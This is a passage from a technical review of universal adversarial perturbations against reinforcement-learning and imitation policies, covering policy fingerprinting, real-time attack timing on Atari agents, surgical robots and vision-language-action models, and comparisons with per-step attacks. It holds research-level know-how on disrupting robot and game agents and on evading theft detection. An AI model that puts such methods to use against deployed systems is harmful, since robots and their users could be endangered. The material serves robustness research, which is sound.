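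To check whether a suspect policy is stolen, a trusted judge lets it play ten episodes and adds one fingerprint to 40 consecutive states in each. The judge also gives the perturbed states to the owner's policy. If the two policies agree in at least half of the 40 states, that fingerprint counts as a vote for "stolen", and the majority decides. The judge doesn't need the suspect's weights. The fingerprints appear in only 2–5% of the states in an episode, with an average impact of 0.01–0.02 in Pong and 0.18–0.28 in MsPacman.

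Tekgul and Asokan tested six policies, trained with A2C, DQN and PPO on Pong and MsPacman. FLARE identified every unmodified copy, with agreement close to 100% in most cases, and did not flag any independent policy as a copy. However, the only independent policies trained with the same algorithm as the owner's policy were the five that FLARE had used to build the fingerprints. The test therefore omits the hardest case, a new policy trained with the same algorithm.

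### What happens when a thief modifies the copy

Fine-tuning did not hide stolen Pong agents, which still agreed with the original in 88–95% of the perturbed states after up to 200 more episodes of training. Two of the three MsPacman agents escaped identification, but their scores fell sharply, with impacts of 0.40 to 0.87. Tekgul and Asokan count these cases in FLARE's favour because the thief has ruined the agent. However, the cases give little evidence about whether FLARE would identify a stolen agent that still played well after fine-tuning.

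The fingerprints survived partly because FLARE uses the full perturbation bound. The iterative search behind UAP-S stops soon after it crosses a decision boundary, so a small change in the weights can move the boundary past the perturbed state. For a fine-tuned copy of a DQN agent in Pong, agreement with the original was only 12% under perturbations from that search, compared with 92% under FLARE's, in states where the two agents normally take the same action.

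Adversarial training was a more effective way to evade identification. It cut a stolen Pong agent's agreement with the original to 4% without lowering its score, and none of the ten fingerprints identified the agent. This supports Korkmaz's later finding that adversarial training changes the directions to which a policy is sensitive. The method failed in Pong when the owner had adversarially trained the policy before computing the fingerprints, and eight or nine of the ten still identified the copy.

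### How shared and private directions can both exist

Korkmaz's experiments measure lost score, while FLARE measures whether two policies take the same action. If a pattern makes one Pong agent always move up and another always move down, both lose, but they never take the same action. A fingerprint that passes FLARE's test could therefore still harm independent policies.

Even with the same measure, two policies can have both kinds of direction. Suppose policies A and B each choose between two actions using three input values, x, y and z. Action 1's lead over action 2 is x + 2y in policy A and x + 2z in policy B. Both policies respond to x, but only A responds to y and only B to z. The table shows three patterns within a bound of 0.1.

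| Pattern (x, y, z) | Change in A's lead | Change in B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, −0.10, 0.00) | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| (−0.10, −0.10, 0.05) | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| (−0.10, −0.10, −0.10) | −0.30 | −0.30 |

An attacker who knows only policy A would find the pattern in the top row, which affects B a little because both policies use x. FLARE's objective favours the pattern in the middle row, where the change in z cancels the effect on B. An attacker who knows both policies would choose the pattern in the bottom row. All three are equally strong against A, so an attacker or owner can decide whether the pattern transfers without weakening its effect on A.

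Atari policies leave much more room for such choices because a pattern has 28,224 values to adjust. If the policies were linear and had four actions, the pattern would have to satisfy only three equations to leave one policy's actions unchanged, or 15 for five policies. Deep policies impose more conditions because their gradients vary between states. Even so, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found five nearly perpendicular universal perturbations for one image classifier.

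The extent to which perturbations transfer between policies varies widely when the objective does not discourage transfer. Tekgul and Asokan computed perturbations on one policy, without FLARE's second loss term or its transfer test, and applied them to another policy trained with the same algorithm. At a bound of 0.05, the two policies chose the same action in 56% of states for PPO in Pong, 37% for DQN in Pong and 0% for A2C in MsPacman. Random choices among the four actions would agree 25% of the time.

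Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, found similar variation in simulated robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations. In a can-moving task, a universal perturbation computed on a diffusion policy (which produces actions by gradually removing noise) cut the success rate of a simpler imitation policy to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. In a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, a perturbation computed on the simpler policy barely affected the diffusion policy, which succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 96% under random noise. But it cut the success rate of separately trained policies of the simpler kind from 64% to 7%. All the policies use the same type of image encoder, and Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the transfer comes from shared visual features, similar networks, similar training losses or similar behaviour.

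## What the attacker must do between two frames

If one pattern works in many states, the attacker can finish the slow computation before the episode starts. The attack is then faster during play and needs less access to the victim. Against Atari agents, the timings suggest that needing less access matters more than the speed researchers usually stress, because the standard per-step attack is also fast enough.

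### The deadline

A game or robot keeps running while an attacker computes. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes this problem for voice commands, where an attacker must use the sound already heard to disturb the sound still to come. *ROOM* (2022) points out that iterative attacks assume unlimited time for each input.

Tekgul and Marchal define the time available as

T_max = 1/(frame rate) − response time

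At 60 frames a second, Pong shows a new frame every 16.7 ms. The victim uses part of that time to run the state through its network and carry out the action. This response time is about 0.4 ms for the DQN agent and about 1 ms for the PPO and A2C agents, so the attacker has 16.3 ms against DQN and 15.7 ms against the other two. An attacker who takes longer has to delay the game.

This limit is strict for an agent that acts only on every fourth frame, because its decisions are 66.7 ms apart. An attack that took 20 ms would delay each action slightly without making the agent miss a decision. In research experiments, the emulator also normally waits for the agent's next action, so the deadline is a test of which attacks would keep up with a game that doesn't wait.

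### What each attack costs

The table gives average timings that Tekgul and Marchal measured on one computer with a Quadro P5000 graphics card. Adding a stored pattern took 0.027 ms in Pong and about the same for the two simulated robots. The column for averaged gradients covers both OSFW, which computes them during every episode, and OSFW(U), which computes them once beforehand.

| Victim | Deadline | FGSM, per decision | Averaged gradients | UAP-S, in advance | UAP-O, in advance |
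|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 5.3 s | 36.4 s | 138.3 s |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 7.0 s | 41.9 s | 138.3 s |
| Pong, A2C | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 7.2 s | 11.4 s | 55.5 s |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 0.02 s | 8.75 s | Same as UAP-S |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 0.02 s | 35.9 s | Same as UAP-S |

The search times are rough. For UAP-S against the DQN agent, the standard deviation was 21.1 s. The UAP-O entries for DQN and PPO are identical, including their standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error.

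OSFW is the only attack here that misses the deadline. Tekgul and Marchal calculate how many states it misses in Pong by dividing its computing time by four times the deadline, since the agent acts on every fourth frame. This gives 5.3 / (4 × 0.0163) ≈ 81 states for the DQN agent, about 112 for PPO and 115 for A2C, with an average of just over 100. The victim would play undisturbed for six or seven seconds, in addition to the frames the attacker has to watch first. For the robots, the delay is only two or three steps, which should hardly matter.

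FGSM easily meets the deadline, using 8% of the available time against the DQN agent. If each further gradient step took as long as the first, an attacker could run twelve steps per decision against DQN and seven against PPO or A2C. A short iterative attack would therefore also be fast enough, but one with hundreds of steps would not.

This weakens one of the arguments for precomputed masks. Hussenot and colleagues write that computing a gradient at every step is not feasible in real time, but they later treat FGSM as usable in real time, only slower than their masks. The Pong timings support the later statement. The timings also suggest that an attacker could run at least a simple version of the multi-step attacks that Hussenot and colleagues left out of their final comparison because they considered them too slow.

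### When the preparation pays off

Adding a stored pattern is about 48 times as fast as FGSM against the DQN agent, but the attacker first has to spend 36.4 s on the UAP-S search. The total computing time breaks even as follows:

- Time saved per decision: 1.3 ms − 0.027 ms = 1.273 ms
- Decisions needed: 36.4 s / 1.273 ms ≈ 28,600
- Playing time at 15 decisions a second: 28,600 / 15 ≈ 1,900 s, or 32 minutes

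If the search took one standard deviation less or more than the average, the break-even time would be 13 or 50 minutes. OSFW(U) breaks even in under five minutes, while UAP-O takes about two hours. Against the A2C agent, where the search is shorter and FGSM is slower, UAP-S breaks even in six minutes. None of these figures includes the time to record an episode.

The attacker can prepare once for many games or many copies of the same agent. But the preparation takes only half a minute of computing before a game, so saving computing time is a weak reason to use a universal perturbation against a network this small.

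Preparation can also take much more work than this. Schott and colleagues estimate it at tens to thousands of forward and backward passes. The UAP-S search took as long as 28,000 FGSM computations. CopyCAT requires even more, since with six actions, a single pass through its 10,000 recorded observations takes 60,000 gradients, one for each pairing of observation and mask. The version of CopyCAT for attackers without the victim's weights makes 100 passes for each of 600 candidate masks. If the recording and batch size are the same, that comes to 75 million updates, each involving four proxy networks.

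### Reading the feed and rewriting memory

To perturb the full stack with FGSM, the attacker has to read the current state, compute a gradient and change all four frames. Changing the frames is the hardest step because the perturbation for the three older frames depends on the newest one. By the time the attacker can compute it, the older frames are already in the agent's memory, so this version of FGSM needs write access to that memory.

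A stored pattern is ready before the frame arrives, so the attacker can add it to the frame before the policy receives it. The table shows what each attack requires during play.

| Attack | Sees the current state | Computes a gradient | Rewrites stored frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the full stack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FGSM on the newest frame | Yes | Yes | No |
| CopyCAT | Yes, to choose a mask | No | No |
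| UAP-S, OSFW(U) | No | No | Only if the agent reuses frames |
| UAP-O | No | No | No |

A per-step attack doesn't always need write access to the agent's memory. Hussenot and colleagues, for example, used a version of FGSM that perturbs only the newest frame. An attacker who relayed the last four frames to the agent can also reconstruct the state without reading its memory. Write access is also unnecessary in Walker2d and Humanoid, where the state is a single observation and there are no older ones to rewrite. Tekgul and Marchal say that FGSM needs write access in these tasks too, but this conflicts with their own description of the state.

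An attacker with a single stored pattern doesn't have to read anything during play. This advantage over FGSM lasts however fast the attacker's computer is, because FGSM needs the current frame to compute each perturbation. *Off the Rails* (2026), which tests attacks on driving systems, similarly notes that a precomputed perturbation remains usable when the attacker can't access the system's internal features or output and so can't optimise a new one for each frame.

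CopyCAT loses part of this advantage because its target policy has to process every state to choose a mask, although Hussenot and colleagues describe the attack as needing no additional computation during play. If the target policy's network is about as fast as the DQN victim's, this step takes up to 0.4 ms. That is about fifteen times as long as adding the mask, but less than a third of the time for FGSM, which would also need the target policy's choice.

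### What remains difficult

Before play, the attacker needs the victim's weights or a good substitute for them. Tekgul and Marchal rule out attacks that query the victim because they need many queries per state, which is too slow for real time. That objection applies to queries made during play. An attacker who can query the victim in advance could still use those queries to prepare a fixed pattern. For future work, Tekgul and Marchal instead propose extracting a copy of the policy and computing a pattern that transfers from it to the victim.

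The attacker also needs a recording of the victim's play, lasting one episode for UAP-S, UAP-O or OSFW(U) and about 11 minutes for CopyCAT.

Finally, the attacker has to get the pattern into the victim's observations and keep it there. Someone who controls the video feed could do damage more simply, for example by replacing frames. Tekgul and Marchal exclude swapped frames and random noise from their attacks because a defender could easily detect either one. A subtle pattern is therefore worth the effort mainly when the attacker needs to stay unnoticed.

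### Large robot policies

Speed matters more against the large policies that now control robots. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists response times of about 160 ms for OpenVLA and 100 ms for π0, two such models. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33 ms, so the Atari formula would give a negative deadline.

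These robots can keep moving because many policies predict several actions at once. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the model predicts ten actions and the robot carries out five before switching to the next prediction. The attacker then has the time those five actions take, minus the response time. At 20 actions a second and a response time of 100 ms, this would be 150 ms. The attacker has less time if the robot uses every frame. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) describes a version of π0 fast enough to process all 30 frames a second, which leaves an attacker only part of each 33 ms interval.

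*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how long attacks take on three policies that control a surgical robot. The policies learned by imitating a human operator rather than by reinforcement learning, but the attacker faces the same problem. The per-step attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the perturbation within its bound. Jin and colleagues also trained a small network to generate a new perturbation from each frame. The table gives the time needed to generate and apply the perturbation for one observation, across two surgical tasks.

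| Attack | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Trained generator | 3.6–4.2 ms | 7.4–19.7 ms | 6.6–7.8 ms |
| PGD | 84–111 ms | 4.6–5.3 s | 3.1–3.3 s |

Against Diffusion Policy and π0, PGD is far too slow for live control. π0 is much larger than Diffusion Policy yet took less time to attack, so model size, to which Jin and colleagues attribute the increase in attack time, can't be the whole explanation. Both policies refine noise into actions over several steps, while ACT produces its actions in one pass. To get the gradient of the final action, an attacker has to work back through every refinement step, as Dai and colleagues do when they compute their fixed pattern. With a stored pattern, the attacker does this computation before the robot starts.

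The delay can also reveal the attack. In an informal test, Jin and colleagues showed recordings of attacked runs to nine students, who pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. On average, the students noticed PGD, which visibly slowed the video, after 1.8 s, the generator after 5.2 s and the stored pattern after 6.3 s.

With the trained generator, an attacker can adapt to each frame without computing a gradient during play. The generator would be fast enough for many robots' control cycles, though the attacker still has to read every frame. Wang and colleagues instead try to speed up the gradient steps in their attack on DreamerV3. They report roughly a tenfold cut in time per frame from adjusting 32 coefficients instead of 12,288 pixel values. However, their method still runs a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient for every pixel before reducing it to 32 numbers,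 so the smaller search alone doesn't explain such a large saving.

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shortens the backward pass by attacking only OpenVLA's image encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model. On an H100 graphics card, each gradient step took about 0.06 s, and four to six steps per frame were enough for a strong attack. The paper reports that an earlier method needed about 15 hours to compute one reusable patch, and describes its own attack as several orders of magnitude faster.

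That comparison is misleading for an attacker, because the 15 hours of computing happen before the robot moves, while the 0.24 to 0.36 s are added to every decision. If OpenVLA takes 160 ms to respond, even four gradient steps more than double the time per decision. At six steps per frame, the per-frame attack would match the patch's total computing time after 150,000 decisions, or about seven hours at six decisions a second. The per-frame attack by Zhang and colleagues does require less access, because it needs the weights of only part of the model, whereas the earlier method trains its patch through the whole model.

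## How much strength is lost against perturbations computed at every step

A stored pattern saves time and needs less access during play, but it can't adapt to each observation. In theory, this restriction can only weaken an attack. In experiments, some fixed patterns lost most of the attack's effect, some lost none, and some did more damage than perturbations computed at every step.

### Why the best constant pattern can't win

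Suppose an attacker adds g(s) to each state s, and J(g) is the victim's expected return under that attack. A lower J means a stronger attack. Let D be a set of stored patterns within the bound, and r one pattern in D. Then

min J(g) over all g within the bound ≤ min J(g) over all g that choose from D ≤ J(r)

The attacker on the left can copy any choice from D, and the one in the middle can choose r at every step. If D lacks the most harmful constant pattern, as a set of action masks might, choosing from D may be weaker than using that pattern throughout.

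The attackers must also have the same bound and norm, knowledge of the victim, starting frame and frames to alter. With the usual sliding stack, a per-step attacker who can change only the newest frame can copy UAP-O but not UAP-S, which uses a different pattern at each position in the stack. By the same reasoning, the best UAP-O pattern can't beat the best UAP-S pattern, and a larger bound can't weaken the best attack.

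How much strength is lost depends partly on whether the same action is harmful in every state. Suppose an agent should go up in half the states it visits and down in the other half, and it loses a point for each wrong move. A constant pattern that forces "up" everywhere does half the damage that a per-step attacker could do. If instead one action is disastrous in every state, a constant pattern that forces that action does as much damage as a per-step attack.

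### Why measured attacks break the order

The inequalities compare the best attack of each kind, but FGSM is not the best per-step attack. It takes a single gradient step without checking the result, and its objective is only to make the current action less likely, regardless of which action replaces it. A carefully computed fixed pattern can therefore rival FGSM. In TORCS, one pattern came close to FGSM's damage. CopyCAT's stored masks steered trained agents better than FGSM did, and in JamesBond a fixed direction did far more harm than directions computed anew at each step only to find a nearby change of action.

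FGSM can get weaker as its bound grows. Against a DQN agent in Pong, Tekgul and Marchal measured an average score of −21.0 at a bound of 0.01 but −19.9 at 0.02. Every perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so the best possible attack could not get weaker at the larger bound. FGSM did because it always uses the whole bound, even where a smaller step would work better.

### The best per-step attacker has to plan

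Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out what the strongest possible attacker would do against a fixed policy π. In each state s, the attacker shows the agent some other input s̃ from a set B(s) of allowed perturbations, while the environment carries on from the true state. The value of s under the strongest attack satisfies

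V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) · Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)]

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward for that step. The attacker's choice of s̃ sets the probabilities of the agent's actions. Those actions bring a reward now and lead to a next state, where the attacker again chooses the best s̃. An agent seeking the best policy solves an equation of the same form, with a maximum over actions in place of the minimum. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the value under the strongest attack.

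The attacker therefore has a reinforcement learning problem of its own, in which the perturbations are the actions. FGSM has nothing that corresponds to V(s′), the term for what happens later. A small example shows how much this can matter. An agent in state A normally earns 1 point per step and stays there. Within the bound, an attacker can make it take action b, which earns 0.5 and stays in A, or action c, which earns 1 but drops the agent into a hole for ten steps without reward before it returns to A. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

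| Action in state A | Reward at that step | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Normal action | 1 | 10 |
| b every time | 0.5 | 5 |
| c every time | 1 | 1.46 |

An attacker who looks only at the next reward chooses b, and an attacker who solves the equation chooses c. FGSM may produce either, depending on which action the gradient step reaches. A constant pattern that forces c would perform as well here as the best planner, and much better than a per-step attack that keeps choosing b.

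Solving the equation exactly requires knowing how the environment behaves and covering every state, which is infeasible for video input. Researchers can approximate the solution by training an attacker through trial and error, but this training isn't guaranteed to find the best attacker. An experiment that compares a universal perturbation only with FGSM may therefore understate how much strength the attacker loses by keeping the perturbation fixed.

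### Return against bound in three Atari games

In the main comparison, Tekgul and Marchal attacked DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They raised the perturbation bound from 0 to 0.01 and averaged the return over ten games at each setting. FGSM was the strongest attack, and in some cases it removed the whole return at a very small bound. UAP-S came second in almost every one of the nine combinations of agent and game. At bounds of 0.004 and above, it cut the return by more than half in all nine. UAP-O, OSFW and OSFW(U) were about equally strong, and random noise had little effect.

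We would expect this order from the theory, even though FGSM is a crude attack. At a bound of 0.01, however, the differences had mostly disappeared, and every attack destroyed the agent's performance except against the PPO agent in Freeway. The table gives average scores for the DQN agents, including scores at two larger bounds.

| Game and clean score | Bound | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
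| Pong, 21 | 0.01 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 21 | 0.02 | −19.9 | −20.8 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 21 | 0.05 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 34 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Freeway, 34 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, 34 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

A Pong score can't fall below −21 or a Freeway score below 0, so most of these results don't show which attack is stronger. But in Freeway at 0.01, UAP-S left the agent with 6% of its score and UAP-O left it with 12%, while FGSM reduced the score to zero.

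Only the smaller bounds can show the full loss of strength from using a fixed pattern, and that loss would look larger against a per-step attack stronger than FGSM. Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary DQN agents with ten gradient steps per state at a bound of 1/255, or about 0.004. Over 50 games, the average score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. At about the same bound, Tekgul and Marchal report only that UAP-S removes more than half of the return. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their agents differently, but it suggests that a universal perturbation needs at most two or three times the bound to bring a DQN agent to the lowest score.

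That loss is small for an attacker who works on an ordinary video feed, because FGSM's advantage should be greatest for the smallest changes, and rounding rules those out. By three grey levels, or 0.012, both kinds of attack leave these DQN agents with almost no reward.

### Two walking robots

Tekgul and Marchal repeated the comparison on Walker2d and Humanoid with bounds up to 0.2, averaging over 50 episodes. FGSM was the strongest attack in Humanoid. In Walker2d, UAP-S lowered the return more than FGSM did at bounds of 0.12 and above, probably because FGSM takes a single gradient step, which is inaccurate over so large a distance, while UAP-S recomputes its direction along the way. All the attacks needed a bound of about 0.2 to be effective.

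This bound is twenty times the Atari one, but the total perturbation can be smaller because the robots have far fewer inputs. Changing all 17 of Walker2d's readings by 0.2 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.82, while changing all 28,224 Atari inputs by 0.01 gives a length of 1.68. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often limit the Euclidean length for physical readings but the largest single change for images, so two bounds with the same value may allow very different attacks.

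More importantly, all of these attacks, including FGSM, aimed at the critic's estimate V, which can fall without the robot acting any worse. Zhang and colleagues, who had trained the PPO agents used in these tests, had already criticised this target and proposed two per-step attacks that avoid the original critic:

- The maximal action difference attack (MAD) looks for the perturbation that changes the agent's action distribution the most.
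- The Robust Sarsa attack watches the agent act and learns new Q-values for its fixed policy, with a penalty that stops them from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. It then perturbs the input so that the agent takes an action with a low Q-value in the true state.

They tested both on ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes per setting. The critic attack in the table lowers V, as the attacks by Tekgul and Marchal do.

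| Environment | Bound | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

In Walker2d, the critic attack did less damage than random noise, while Robust Sarsa cut the return by 80% at a quarter of the bound Tekgul and Marchal needed. In Humanoid, the agent scored slightly higher under the critic attack than without it, but the difference was well within the variation between episodes.

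So UAP-S does about as well as FGSM on these robots, but FGSM is a weak attack there. The gap between UAP-S and Robust Sarsa at a bound of 0.05 would probably be very large. Some of that gap would come from the choice of target, though, and not from keeping the pattern fixed. To separate the two effects, someone would have to fit a constant pattern to Robust Sarsa's Q-values and compare it with the per-step version.

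### Agents that carry an internal state

Wang and colleagues tested a universal perturbation as a baseline for CIVA, their attack on DreamerV3. CIVA takes eight gradient steps per frame within its 32 directions and smooths the result over time. The three tasks were making a simulated walker walk, playing Pong, and playing Crafter, a survival game that rewards achievements such as collecting materials. The agent received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. All attacks had a bound of 24/255 (about 0.094), more than nine times the largest bound in the nine-agent Atari comparison.

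Wang and colleagues fitted the universal pattern in these tests to recorded observations by gradient ascent on a measure of how much the action distribution changes, such as the KL divergence. They did not use DeepFool, and the pattern is neither UAP-S nor UAP-O. The table also includes their versions of MAD and of PA-AD, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's return.

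| Attack | Walker | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952.3 | 21.0 | 10.1 |
| Universal perturbation | 730.9 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| MAD, per step | 934.7 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| PA-AD, per step | 786.8 | 17.0 | 8.1 |
| CIVA, per step | 704.0 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

With the walker, CIVA, which varies its perturbation, lowered the score by only 27 points more than the constant universal perturbation did. The attacks started at step 200 of 1,000, so the agent had probably earned about 190 points by then. Of the remaining 760 or so, the universal perturbation removed 29% and CIVA 33%. In Crafter, the two did equal damage, but CIVA changed the picture much less. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, CIVA's frames scored 0.97 and those with the universal perturbation scored 0.53.

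The universal perturbation lost most of its strength in Pong. CIVA's 86% drop is relative to the clean score of 21, and the agent still finished three points ahead. On the full range from 21 to −21, CIVA removed 43% and the universal perturbation 7%. Tekgul and Marchal's universal perturbations brought a DQN agent to about −20 or lower with a much smaller bound. DreamerV3 may be much harder to disturb, or this universal perturbation may be a poor one. The late start also protected part of the score.

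The constant pattern did better than MAD and PA-AD with the walker and in Crafter, although both of those attacks adapt to every frame. Wang and colleagues suggest that DreamerV3's internal state, which combines information from many frames, dilutes perturbations that keep changing. If so, the effect of a constant perturbation could build up over time, while the effects of changing ones cancel out. The best per-step attack would still be at least as strong as a constant one, because it could apply the same perturbation at every step. But it would need to take the victim's internal state into account, since the current frame alone no longer determines the action.

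Their ablation barely supports this explanation. Without the smoothing, CIVA's perturbations changed almost three times as much from frame to frame, yet the walker's return fell slightly further, to 696.7. The set of directions mattered more. When Wang and colleagues let the per-step search change all 12,288 pixel values freely, with no smoothing, the return fell only to 832.2. That search could in principle have found every perturbation available to CIVA. Either it didn't optimise well, or it found perturbations that lowered the critic's estimate but hardly affected the walker's movement, as the critic attack did in Walker2d.

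MAD may also have been at a disadvantage. With no perturbation, the two action distributions are identical, so their KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient steps can't leave this point, and therefore add noise to theirs. The pseudocode that Wang and colleagues give for MAD starts each frame from a zero perturbation and adds no noise. Numerical error or randomness in the victim must have moved MAD away from zero, but it had only a few steps per frame to recover. The universal pattern also starts from zero, but a bad start matters less because it is computed over many passes through the recording.

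The reported scores also call for some caution. They are supposed to be averages over five episodes, yet all seven Pong scores in the comparison are whole numbers and all seven Crafter scores end in .1, which is unlikely if the episodes differed from one another. If the episodes were nearly identical, each score reflects little more than one game, and a one-point difference between attacks is not meaningful. CIVA's 15-point lead over the constant pattern in Pong is harder to dismiss, though it still comes from one trained agent.

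### Surgical robots, robot arms and a defended agent

The gap is clearer in Jin and colleagues' experiments on a real surgical robot, where both attacks were designed to move the policy's output away from its normal action. They ran ten trials for each of three policies on two tasks, removing tissue fragments and suturing, both on artificial tissue. Across the six combinations, the robot succeeded in 43 of 60 trials without an attack, 40 with random noise, 17 with a universal perturbation and none with PGD.

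The loss varied a good deal between policies. In the tissue-removal task, the universal perturbation stopped π0 in all ten trials but ACT in only four. Some of the loss arises because PGD had more computing time than an attacker on a live robot would have. It was far too slow for live use against two of the three policies. Jin and colleagues don't state the size of the perturbation bound, so we can't compare these results with the Atari curves.

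Neither attack had much control when the goal was to push one joint in a chosen direction. The universal perturbation shifted the joint's movement in the intended direction by at most 0.7% of its normal amount, and PGD moved it slightly the wrong way in four of the six combinations. Both attacks still caused many trials to fail, with the robot succeeding in 20 of 60 under the universal perturbation and two of 60 under PGD.

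Even an experiment without a per-step attack can limit how large the gap could be. In tests by Kalra and colleagues, universal perturbations with a bound of 0.0625 left all five kinds of imitation policy with success rates of at most 5% in the can-moving task and 2% in the nut-fitting task, so a per-step attack could have lowered those rates only slightly further. In a simpler task, lifting a cube, Diffusion Policy still succeeded 47% of the time and VQ-BeT 41%, which left plenty of room for a per-step attack to do better.

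Fixed changes can also lower an agent's score more than per-step perturbations when they aren't held to the pixel limit. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a Freeway agent defended by a diffusion model that removes perturbations from its input. The agent's average score was 28.5 to 29.4 under PGD and three other per-step attacks with a bound of 15/255 (0.059), 27.2 when every frame was rotated by one degree, and 26.8 when every frame was shifted slightly.

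A rotation is the same operation in every state, but it isn't a universal perturbation in the usual sense, because the change to each pixel depends on the picture. It can also change a pixel at the edge of a car by far more than 15/255. The per-step attacks were held to that limit, and the defence was good at removing the kind of noise they produced. When Sun and colleagues removed the limit for a per-step attack and used a diffusion model to generate a realistic but false frame at each step, the score fell to 21.8 in one version and 10.6 in another.

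## Fixed perturbations on robots and network intrusion detectors

Most of the victims described so far learned from rewards, but few of the robots that researchers have attacked with fixed perturbations did. The toy robot in the experiments by Pan and colleagues learned from rewards, as do some network intrusion detectors. The robot arms learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. In this kind of training, a network receives recorded camera images and learns to output the action that a human operator took at each moment.

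An imitation policy usually has no Q-values or critic to attack, so the attacker raises the policy's training loss or pushes its output away from the normal action. It also has no game score, so researchers count completed tasks. This measure is strict, since a robot that drops a can just short of the bin scores the same as one that never moves. Imitation policies may also be easier to disrupt because demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes in training and learns how to recover from them.

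### A printed patch in front of a toy robot

Pan and colleagues trained an Anki Vector, a small robot with a camera, to drive around a closed playground. It could go forward, turn left or turn right. It gained 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for a collision. The attacker printed a pattern and mounted a piece of it where the robot would see it, without altering the video feed. The pattern was meant to make the robot take the action its network rated lowest for the original view.

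A printed patch is harder to design than a digital perturbation, which changes the same pixels by the same amounts in every frame. The patch hides whatever is behind it, and its image moves and changes shape as the robot drives. A flat patch looks half as wide from 60 degrees to one side as it does from the front, and it covers a quarter as many pixels from twice the distance. Lighting changes its brightness, the printer can't reproduce every colour, and the camera adds noise. The patch is fixed, but the change to the input differs from frame to frame, so the attacker needs a pattern that works on average over many positions, angles and brightness levels. However, the usual perturbation bound no longer applies, so the patch can be as bright or dark as the printer allows, though only within its own area.

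Pan and colleagues tried five positions for the patch and viewed it from 50 angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. They compared a patch computed from the network's weights with one computed only by querying the network. They made both with the sequential method that averages gradients over several frames.

| Position of the patch | Success, computed from weights | Success, computed from queries |
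|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

Mounting the patch in the wrong place weakens the attack more than not having the weights. Moving the patch from the front to the left weakens it by 22 percentage points, while relying on queries weakens it by between 4 and 10.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a control, such as a blank sheet or a random print in the same place, to show how much the pattern itself contributed. A robot choosing at random among three actions would take the attacker's action a third of the time, which is as often as the real robot took it with the patch on the left. A trained robot should rarely choose the worst action, but the attacker picked that action for the original view, and it may be sensible from another angle. The test also measures how often the patch works from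 a given viewpoint, not how often the robot crashes on a drive. One wrong action next to a wall may be enough for a crash, but in the middle of the playground the robot can correct it a moment later.

### Five ways of learning from demonstrations

Kalra and colleagues went back to perturbations added directly to the image, and compared five kinds of imitation policy on simulated robot arms:

- Vanilla behaviour cloning outputs one action for each observation.
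- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and outputs a mixture of several possible actions.
- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and takes the best one.
- Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a short sequence of actions.
- VQ-BeT chooses from a learned vocabulary of short movements and then adjusts the choice.

The attacker perturbed the images from both cameras, one in front of the robot and one on its wrist, but not the readings from the robot's joints. The perturbation made nearly every policy fail in the two harder tasks, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a rod, so the table gives success rates for lifting a cube, again with a bound of 0.0625. "Another copy" means the attacker computed the perturbation on a separately trained policy of the same kind.

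| Policy | No attack | Computed on the victim | Computed on another copy | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97% | 7% | 77% | 100% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% | 0% | 23% | 41% |
| IBC | 76% | 69% | 83% | 76% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
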